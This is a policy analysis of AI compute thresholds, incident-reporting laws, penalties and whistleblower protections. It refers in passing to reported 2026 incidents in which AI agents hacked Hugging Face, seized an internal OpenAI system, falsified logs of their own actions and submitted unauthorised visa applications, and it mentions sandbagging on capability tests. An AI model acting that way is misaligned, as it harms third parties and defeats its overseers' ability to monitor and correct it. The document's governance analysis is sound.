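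California's law addresses the teacher model more directly. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it ever releases the model. The student model might fall outside the definition of a frontier model, but the law would still apply to the company.

A developer can expand a finished model by adding untrained parameters, then train the larger version, which learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20 to 76 percent. The EU guidelines require developers to include the compute behind any weights they start from, so splitting training into two stages does not by itself lower the reported total. But if expansion halved the compute needed, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch would take 7.5 × 10^24, and its developer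 could correctly report that it was below the threshold.

**Using more compute at the time of use.** Running a trained model is called inference. A model often gives better answers if it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. None of this adds to its training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

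effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. To match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute.

Ord gives several reasons why this will not always work. Extra inference helps most when answers are easy to check or a task has many steps, and many techniques improve little beyond a certain amount of compute. Extra inference also makes every answer more expensive, which is a problem when serving millions of customers. But a developer that needs the higher performance for only a few important tasks could afford a very large increase.

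Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and add that to the model's compute total. Ord sees a serious difficulty with such rules, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would then depend on how somebody was using it. A customer could push a model over the threshold months after its developer had correctly declared it below. As an alternative, he suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had the training needed to benefit from extra inference, though he accepts that this would be more complicated to apply.

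*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three threshold regimes and finds that none takes inference into account. It also rates twenty ways to govern inference directly by monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of a model, and finds that commercial providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. However, these fifteen depend on the cooperation of the company running the model, and none of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. An authority that relied on these tools would therefore get more data from companies but little protection against a company that wanted to mislead it. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

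### Telling avoidance from efficiency

All of these techniques have ordinary commercial uses. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and expanding an old model saves money. A company trying to cut its costs could take the same steps as one trying to avoid a reporting duty, and only internal documents or witnesses might show the difference.

None of these studies documents a developer that deliberately kept a model below a threshold to escape the law. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do this. Erben and colleagues consider whether companies might hide compute by combining several models, and see no evidence that this would become common. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few developers publish full training figures.

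Deliberate avoidance might show up in statistics, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. If developers were trying to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, suspiciously many models would fall just below it and few just above. But the EU requires notification only from developers above the threshold, so the Commission would not routinely receive compute figures for the models just below it.

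Companies at the frontier also have strong reasons to go far beyond these limits. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. One was Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To get below the threshold, Meta would have had to cut its compute by 74 percent, which would have weakened the model unless more efficient training made up the difference. Developers have usually used such efficiency gains to build bigger models. Staying below the threshold is more tempting for a company a little behind the frontier, whose next model would only narrowly exceed it.

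Efficiency gains can weaken a compute threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. To punish a developer for evasion, an authority would need evidence of intent. But for an international body that wants to know which powerful models exist, a model missing from the declarations is a problem whether or not the developer meant to avoid the threshold.

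### Better thresholds

Cumulative counting, which the EU already uses, stops a developer from avoiding a threshold by dividing one large total into several small ones. It can also overstate how capable a model is. If a developer combined five models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25, but the result would probably be less capable than a single model trained with that much. For some combinations of this kind, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component. That would put the total at 9 × 10^24 and, as they acknowledge, allow a developer to hide most of the compute. Overcounting is the safer error for a reporting duty, because a developer that reports unnecessarily can explain why its model is less capable than the total suggests.

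Lowering the threshold would make it harder for developers to stay below it by any method that reduces training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest dividing it by ten for models built by reusing others. They found that by the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Erben and colleagues instead want to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because they think 10^25 includes too many older models for regulators to evaluate properly.

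These proposals conflict only if a single threshold triggers every duty. Receiving a short declaration about a model takes far less work than evaluating it thoroughly, so an authority could ask for declarations from 10^24 FLOP and reserve the demanding duties for models above 10^26. To stay out of its records, a developer would then have to keep to a hundredth of the compute that triggers the full duties, which is much harder than cutting compute by a tenth. The EU has the beginnings of such a system. Developers of general-purpose models, a category that starts at roughly 10^23 FLOP, must keep technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request, with exceptions for some open-source models.

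Governments will have to revise any threshold they choose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to do this quickly. The European Commission can change the EU threshold through secondary legislation, but California's Department of Technology can only advise the state legislature on changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In preparing its advice, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

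Some proposals add a spending test. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered new models only if they took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million, so a developer could escape by staying below either figure. Casper and colleagues would apply the duties to a developer that passed either one. Separate triggers would be more likely to catch both a company that pays people to write its training data, which takes a lot of money but little compute, and one that generates the data by machine, which takes a lot of compute but less money. But spending is no easier to define than compute. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard rule on whether to include salaries or experiments, and that the price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year.

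A capability test does not depend on the developer's own calculation of training compute. The European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25, which is the best available answer to distillation and other efficient methods. However, capability tests are possible only after training, and a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose. Outsiders also cannot test a model they do not know about, so an unreleased teacher model would go untested unless the law required developers to declare it. EU duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, whereas California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training. An international system would need the Californian approach to cover the models companies have built as well as those they sell.

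It would also need common counting rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also later training and inference. The developer in the first example could report 7 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on its country's rules. If declarations mixed these totals, they would be as hard to compare as the chemical trade figures that importing and exporting states send to the OPCW.

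Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports, in which a developer lists each activity, the compute it used and the reason for any exclusion. With these reports, an international body could apply one counting rule to every country and recalculate old totals if the rule changed. Casper and colleagues recognise that developers would have to reveal more about their methods, which is a security risk. The figures would still come from the company, but to hide its data generation, a developer would have to falsify or omit a specific entry. At present, it may only need to choose a counting method that excludes it.

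## National laws that compel AI developers to report

The European Union, China and three American states have laws that require AI developers to send information to the authorities. The United States has no such federal law, though bills are pending in Congress. Most of these laws could give an international body some information about incidents, but regulators routinely learn about training compute only under the EU's law.

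### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute to notify the European Commission and include information showing that the model has met the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of these models. Its AI Office can also request technical documents, which must state the model's training compute, training time and energy use.

Officials can use these figures to check whether a declaration is consistent. Suppose a developer says it trained a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips and used 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which matches the declaration. A developer that hid half its chips would have to falsify the energy figure too. But the company supplies all these figures, and they don't show how much of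 the chips' capacity it used.

Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days if its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must then send updates and a final report.

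The code is the most likely reason OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has signed the code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers over developers of general-purpose models began. It can now demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are strong, but it is up to the AI Office when to use them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that the Act's text does not require developers to have outsiders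 evaluate their models.

### California

California's SB 53 requires a covered developer that releases a new model to publish a report giving the release date, the intended uses and the kinds of output the model produces, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The listed items do not include training compute. Readers can infer that the model's training compute was above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they cannot tell whether it was slightly more than that or fifty times as much.

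Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Anthropic revised both the number and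 the explanation of its cybersecurity incidents within about two months of disclosing them. Under California's rule, a company in that position could leave its original report unchanged.

Members of the public can also submit reports, so a victim could tell the state about an incident that the developer had missed or concealed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The incident-reporting section does not give the office power to demand logs or question engineers.

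### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and obtained users' credentials. California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the published accounts of the breach describes harm on this scale.

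Deception would have been the best argument for requiring a report. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions, but the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, so it would have been hard to show that they materially increased catastrophic risk.

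OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

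This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and perhaps some failed attacks on outsiders. It would probably not cover the events of 5 July, because no third party was involved when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of one of its internal systems. It is also unclear whether it would cover the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted through a public form. The duty to monitor might achieve more than the new definition, since OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand the warnings it had.

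California has meanwhile used its general legal powers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about the security and risks of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more than the short report SB 53 requires, but officials have to know about an incident first, and they knew about this one because the companies had announced it.

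### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A 72-hour limit would not have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face breach any sooner. Counted from the moment OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

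Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use outside evaluators, while California's and New York's laws only require them to disclose whether they did. CSIS found that earlier versions of the California and New York laws also contained the requirement. New York's legislators dropped it after fierce opposition, and California's added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

CSIS compared American and international frameworks and identified four recurring duties for developers: to assess risks, take measures to reduce them, write a safety framework and publish at least part of it. These duties do not include declaring how much compute each training run used.

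### The federal compute reports that never began

An executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 would have required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. They would also have had to report how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters would have had to declare each cluster's location and computing power, so that officials could compare the declared training runs with the available capacity.

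In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. After reporting a training run, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. If a reporting system depends on an executive order, a president can end it in a day, and foreign governments would have no say.

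### The White House demand and the September accord

US federal law still imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that older laws apply to some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. These laws may not require a company to disclose alarming behaviour that it discovers in testing.

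In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

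The demand therefore depends on the administration's influence over the companies, which is considerable because the government buys AI products and can investigate the firms that make them. A foreign government could not rely on a demand that new officials might drop. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is designing a reporting system, and the 120 days allowed for its work end in mid-February 2027. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, which would be a form of safe harbour.

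The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published the voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. The guidance also covers near misses, and according to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the causes. Such guidance could become binding under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own incident rules if the document's reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the document would then break state law by failing to comply with it. The document need not require reports to California, so the state could receive less information than under its own rules.

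The administration's other instrument is an accord that AI company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Reuters (December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) named six companies that had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

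The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due only at the end of January, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. They will also hire their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The accord could still produce useful information if auditors send their findings to the government and someone repeats part of their work, but neither is certain.

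### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of this into law. It would sort developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending on AI, and each tier would keep the duties of the one before. The table follows the sponsors' explanation of the bill in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

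| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; register; have an audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
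| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The register would give the government a list of companies to expect filings from, though it would not include developers in the lowest tier. The duties listed in the sponsors' summary do not include regular declarations of training compute.

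The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an incident much more broadly than California does. Under the bill, losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to a model's weights. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, and so might OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents controlled an internal system. Under the bill's 72-hour deadline, a report on that discovery would have been due by 8 July, three days before the breach began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents contained within its own network were still under control.

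The auditing rules partly address the problem of auditors who want to please their clients. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it. The organisations that verify the largest developers have a stronger reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalty resembles the Gujarat experiment's bonus for accurate readings, except that officials would normally learn of an error only after something had gone wrong.

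The official in charge could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations for frontier models. The sponsors' summary lists California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the law. An international body would find a single national standard easier to work with than three state ones, and the bill's incident reporting rules would be broader than California's. But the bill would replace a law already in force with an untested one. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband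 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' victories in the November elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties with Europe, but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

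A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would address luck more directly by making developers report some near misses in which their own safeguards did nothing to prevent harm. For example, a developer whose agent tried to insert malicious code into a widely used program would have to report the attempt if it had posed a serious risk to the public, even if a volunteer happened to reject the code. According to LegiScan, the bill has been with a House committee since June.

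### China

China's main filing rules apply to services offered to the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing includes details of the training data, the filters for forbidden content and the results of tests on the model's answers. The regulator uses the filing mainly to control what the service outputs, and companies do not have to declare their training compute, however much they use.

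Chinese officials can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. But the measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under the measures.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. The seriousness of an incident depends on measures such as financial losses or the number of people whose data leaked. A Chinese developer whose agents stole a large database might therefore have to report the theft within hours, but it would probably not have to report agents that had escaped its controls and done no measurable damage.

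### What an international body would receive

The monitoring body would depend almost entirely on the European Commission for information about training runs. The Commission may know more about the compute behind some American models than the US government does, because many American developers sell in Europe and must notify it. These notifications would not cover models kept off the EU market.

More countries now collect incident reports, but they define reportable incidents differently. The table applies three of these definitions to events from 2026. California's entry for the Hugging Face breach is official. The others are interpretations of the rules, some of which were not yet in force or were only proposed.

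| Event | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Probably |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI system | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| A model submits real visa applications | Probably not | No | Unclear |
| A model sends police a false murder tip | Probably not | No | Unclear |

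If an international body added up such reports, a country with a broad definition would appear to have more dangerous AI than one with a narrow definition. The totals could also change suddenly if a legislature amended its law.

Governments would also need permission to share the reports they receive. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, to other state agencies and to the federal government. The statute does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that omits companies' names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could not join an international system itself. Its reports would have to go through the federal government, and no federal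 statute specifies how it should handle them.

The EU has a clearer route because the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed adequate protections for it. The Act does not require this sharing, and somebody would still have to negotiate the agreements. China's filing rules have no comparable channel. Its Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which could make it harder for investigators abroad to get information from companies when the government does not share it.

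Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The state laws do not require reports to foreign governments. If an American developer's AI agents damaged a hospital in Kenya, California's law might require a report to the state, but it would not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

### Whether these laws are a good enough base

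An international agreement could build on national reporting laws. A developer that operates in California and the EU must already have staff who recognise incidents and report them to an authority. The agreement could call for copies of those reports, which would be far easier than creating a new system. Legislators have also learned from one another. CSIS finds that moderate laws based on what companies already do have passed, while stricter ones have failed, so an agreement that borrowed from existing laws would be more likely to be accepted. The EU has also shown that a government can require developers to notify it about large training runs without driving them out of its market.

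Sceptics can reply that the laws mostly require similar paperwork, namely safety frameworks and published summaries, while an international body would need numbers and incidents that it could compare. The one American plan for regular compute reports never took effect, and China has no equivalent. California's law did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year. Even when a company reports, most authorities would have to largely trust its account or begin a separate investigation.

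The sceptics are right about training compute, because a system meant to reassure the United States and China about each other cannot rely on notifications to the European Commission. Both countries would need to pass new laws. The supporters have the better argument about incidents, because the offices and legal duties already exist and legislatures can change the definitions that contain the worst defects. For example, one short amendment could remove the requirement of death or injury from California's definition of lost control. Persuading the US or Chinese government to share the resulting reports with a rival would be much harder.

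## Penalties, personal liability and whistleblowers

A company that cares only about money will obey a reporting law if breaking it would cost more than it gains. A false or missing declaration does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

The penalty includes the fine and anything else the company would lose if exposed, such as customers and permits. Governments can make up for weak detection with larger fines, but only up to the legal maximum. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, trace this approach to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that because finding offenders is expensive, an authority should find only some of them and fine those more heavily.

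Very large fines would be needed to deter companies from lying about incidents. A random check of a million of Anthropic's transcripts would have a 1.4 percent chance of detecting such a lie. At that rate, deterring a lie worth $20 million would take a penalty of more than $1.4 billion. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, $40 million would be enough.

### How large the fines are

| Law | Maximum fine | False information it covers |
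|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | False or misleading statements about the company's safety framework |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission |

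California's maximum penalty applies to failing to report an incident as well as to making a false statement, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), mentions only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this section sets no fine for failing to do so.

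Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But revenue greatly overstates what a company gains from a lie. Anthropic would have received most of that money whether or not its reports were truthful, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

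A company that lies in a report gains by avoiding what an honest report would bring, such as a delayed product or a lawsuit. Suppose an honest report would delay a model expected to add 10 percent to Anthropic's revenue. Each day of delay would put off about $18 million in sales. If a fifth of that were profit, one day's delay would cost the company $3.7 million, more than three times California's maximum fine.

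California's $1 million fine hardly affects a company's decision to report an incident. If a company would lose $20 million by reporting and, before any fine, $100 million if it stayed silent and was exposed, it should expect to lose less by reporting when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. The fine lowers that threshold to 19.8 percent.

An amendment cut New York's maximum fines to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and where they operate, and can face a further penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file it or to correct false information. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The daily penalty is small,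 but an international body could use the list to identify which large developers to expect reports from.

The EU's fines can be much larger. A developer with four quarters like Anthropic's third would have an annual turnover of $68 billion and could face a fine of about $2 billion. In the example above, reporting would then be worthwhile even if the chance of exposure was only 1 percent. The European Commission may well choose a much smaller fine, but even a tenth of the maximum would lower the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The Act bases fines on turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, for example, was only $1.4 billion.

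### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can get more honest reports without making harmful acts any cheaper. It offers a reduced fine to anyone who confesses and keeps the full fine for anyone it catches. A guilty party that wants to pay as little as possible will confess if

reduced fine ≤ chance of detection × full fine

Suppose there are 20 developers, eight of which have had a reportable incident, and an authority can thoroughly examine four developers a year. If no developer reports, each has a 20 percent chance of being examined. With a fine of $60 million, a developer that hides an incident would pay $12 million on average. The authority therefore offers a fine of slightly less than $12 million to any developer that reports its own incident.

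All eight now do better by reporting, and the authority can use its four examinations on the other twelve. If one of the eight went back to silence, the authority would have 13 developers to choose from, so that developer would face a 31 percent chance of examination and an expected fine of about $18 million. The reduced fine has made silence riskier without any increase in the authority's budget.

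An incident still costs a developer nearly $12 million, so the developer has almost as much reason as before to prevent one. A complete amnesty would remove that incentive. In safe harbours like those that Kolt and colleagues propose, the size of the penalty discount should depend on how likely the authority was to find out anyway. If the chance was 10 percent, a fair discount is 90 percent. If investigators already have strong evidence and an 80 percent chance of success, it falls to 20 percent. On this reasoning, OpenAI would have deserved a large discount for reporting on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal system. The discount should have been much smaller by 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face already had the address of one of OpenAI's servers.

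Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some people don't confess. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of punishment. Some don't realise they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is regulated as toxic. Others know that their offence is unusually hard to detect.

All of these problems arise with AI. A safe harbour can't be worth more to a company than the penalty it removes. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, complete forgiveness of California's $1 million fine saves a developer $200,000 on average, far less than the cost of a delayed model or a lawsuit. Leniency also can't prompt reports of incidents while they go unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months. A developer whose agents misbehaved only on its own computers knows that outsiders are unlikely to find out. An authority that relied on leniency would hear mostly about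 incidents that somebody else could have exposed, much as NASA does with pilots' mistakes.

### Making executives answer for reports

When a company is fined for a false report, its shareholders bear the cost, while the executive who approved the report may lose nothing. Governments have tried to change this in finance. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially untrue statement. They must also confirm that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

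Convictions are hard to get, though. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

Since 2016, UK banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main part of their business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. This failure is easier to prove than a crime. Regulators also punished Jes Staley for approving, as chief executive of Barclays, a letter that misled the Financial Conduct Authority about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

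Neither system currently does much to deter false declarations by AI companies. The British rules cover financial firms. Sarbanes-Oxley covers listed companies, so it would apply to Anthropic's executives once the company went public, but they would be certifying its reports to investors. A false figure for training compute would matter only if it made those reports materially misleading.

The US crime of making false statements to federal officials has a wider reach. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was voluntary. The offence would cover a lie to the White House task force about an incident, but not normally one in a report sent only to California. Silence is generally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose, and federal law places no general duty on developers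 to report incidents. The offence therefore protects against false declarations much better than against incomplete ones.

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection law. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm caused by "reckless and willful" conduct. If Florida wins, executives will have more reason to worry about harm from their products, but the case does not concern a declaration to an authority.

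Personal liability could also make reports less useful. An executive who risks prison will want lawyers to check every sentence, and the lawyers will tend to replace a clear account with a vague one that nobody can prove false. Some executives might prefer not to know what their monitoring has found. Others might report every trivial event so that nobody could accuse them of an omission. Executives would also find it harder to admit a mistake in a report they had signed. An executive who had certified Anthropic's July account of its incidents would have had a personal reason to resist the harsher explanation the company gave in September.

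Governments could avoid much of this by having executives certify the company's search of its records instead of its explanation. An executive would state which records the company had searched, how, and which were missing. Making a false statement would be an offence only if the executive knew it was false, and the law would protect anyone who promptly corrected an error. Most executives could safely sign such a statement if the company had done the search, and an authority could use it to judge how much weight to give a report of no incidents.

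Any safe harbour would need to fit these rules. The economists Angelucci and Han note that schemes for companies that report themselves often also protect the employees involved, but few schemes cover employees who come forward on their own. If a company can wait and then obtain protection for everyone, its staff have little reason to report first. Offering leniency to the first person to report, whether a manager or an engineer, would give each of them a reason to report early.

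### Employees who report their employers

Whistleblowers can increase the chance of detection without any new technology. If several employees know about a false declaration and each decides independently whether to report it, then

chance that someone reports = 1 − (1 − chance for each person)^number of people who know

If 100 people know about a violation and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. If better protection raised each person's chance to 1 percent, it would be 63 percent. These estimates are probably too high because they treat each person's decision as independent, while colleagues influence one another. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

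SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and whistleblowers who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, according to National Law Review. The law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves, whereas only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from its public records law.

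These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors would not qualify, and a software engineer who happened to see agents taking over an internal system might not either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility. Other Californian employees can rely on a general law that protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But California said the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, so an engineer who warned the state about a similar event might struggle to show the company had broken any reporting law.

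New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, judging by the list of sections published by the New York State Senate. The state's general labour law gives them some protection. It covers current and former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety even if no law has been broken.

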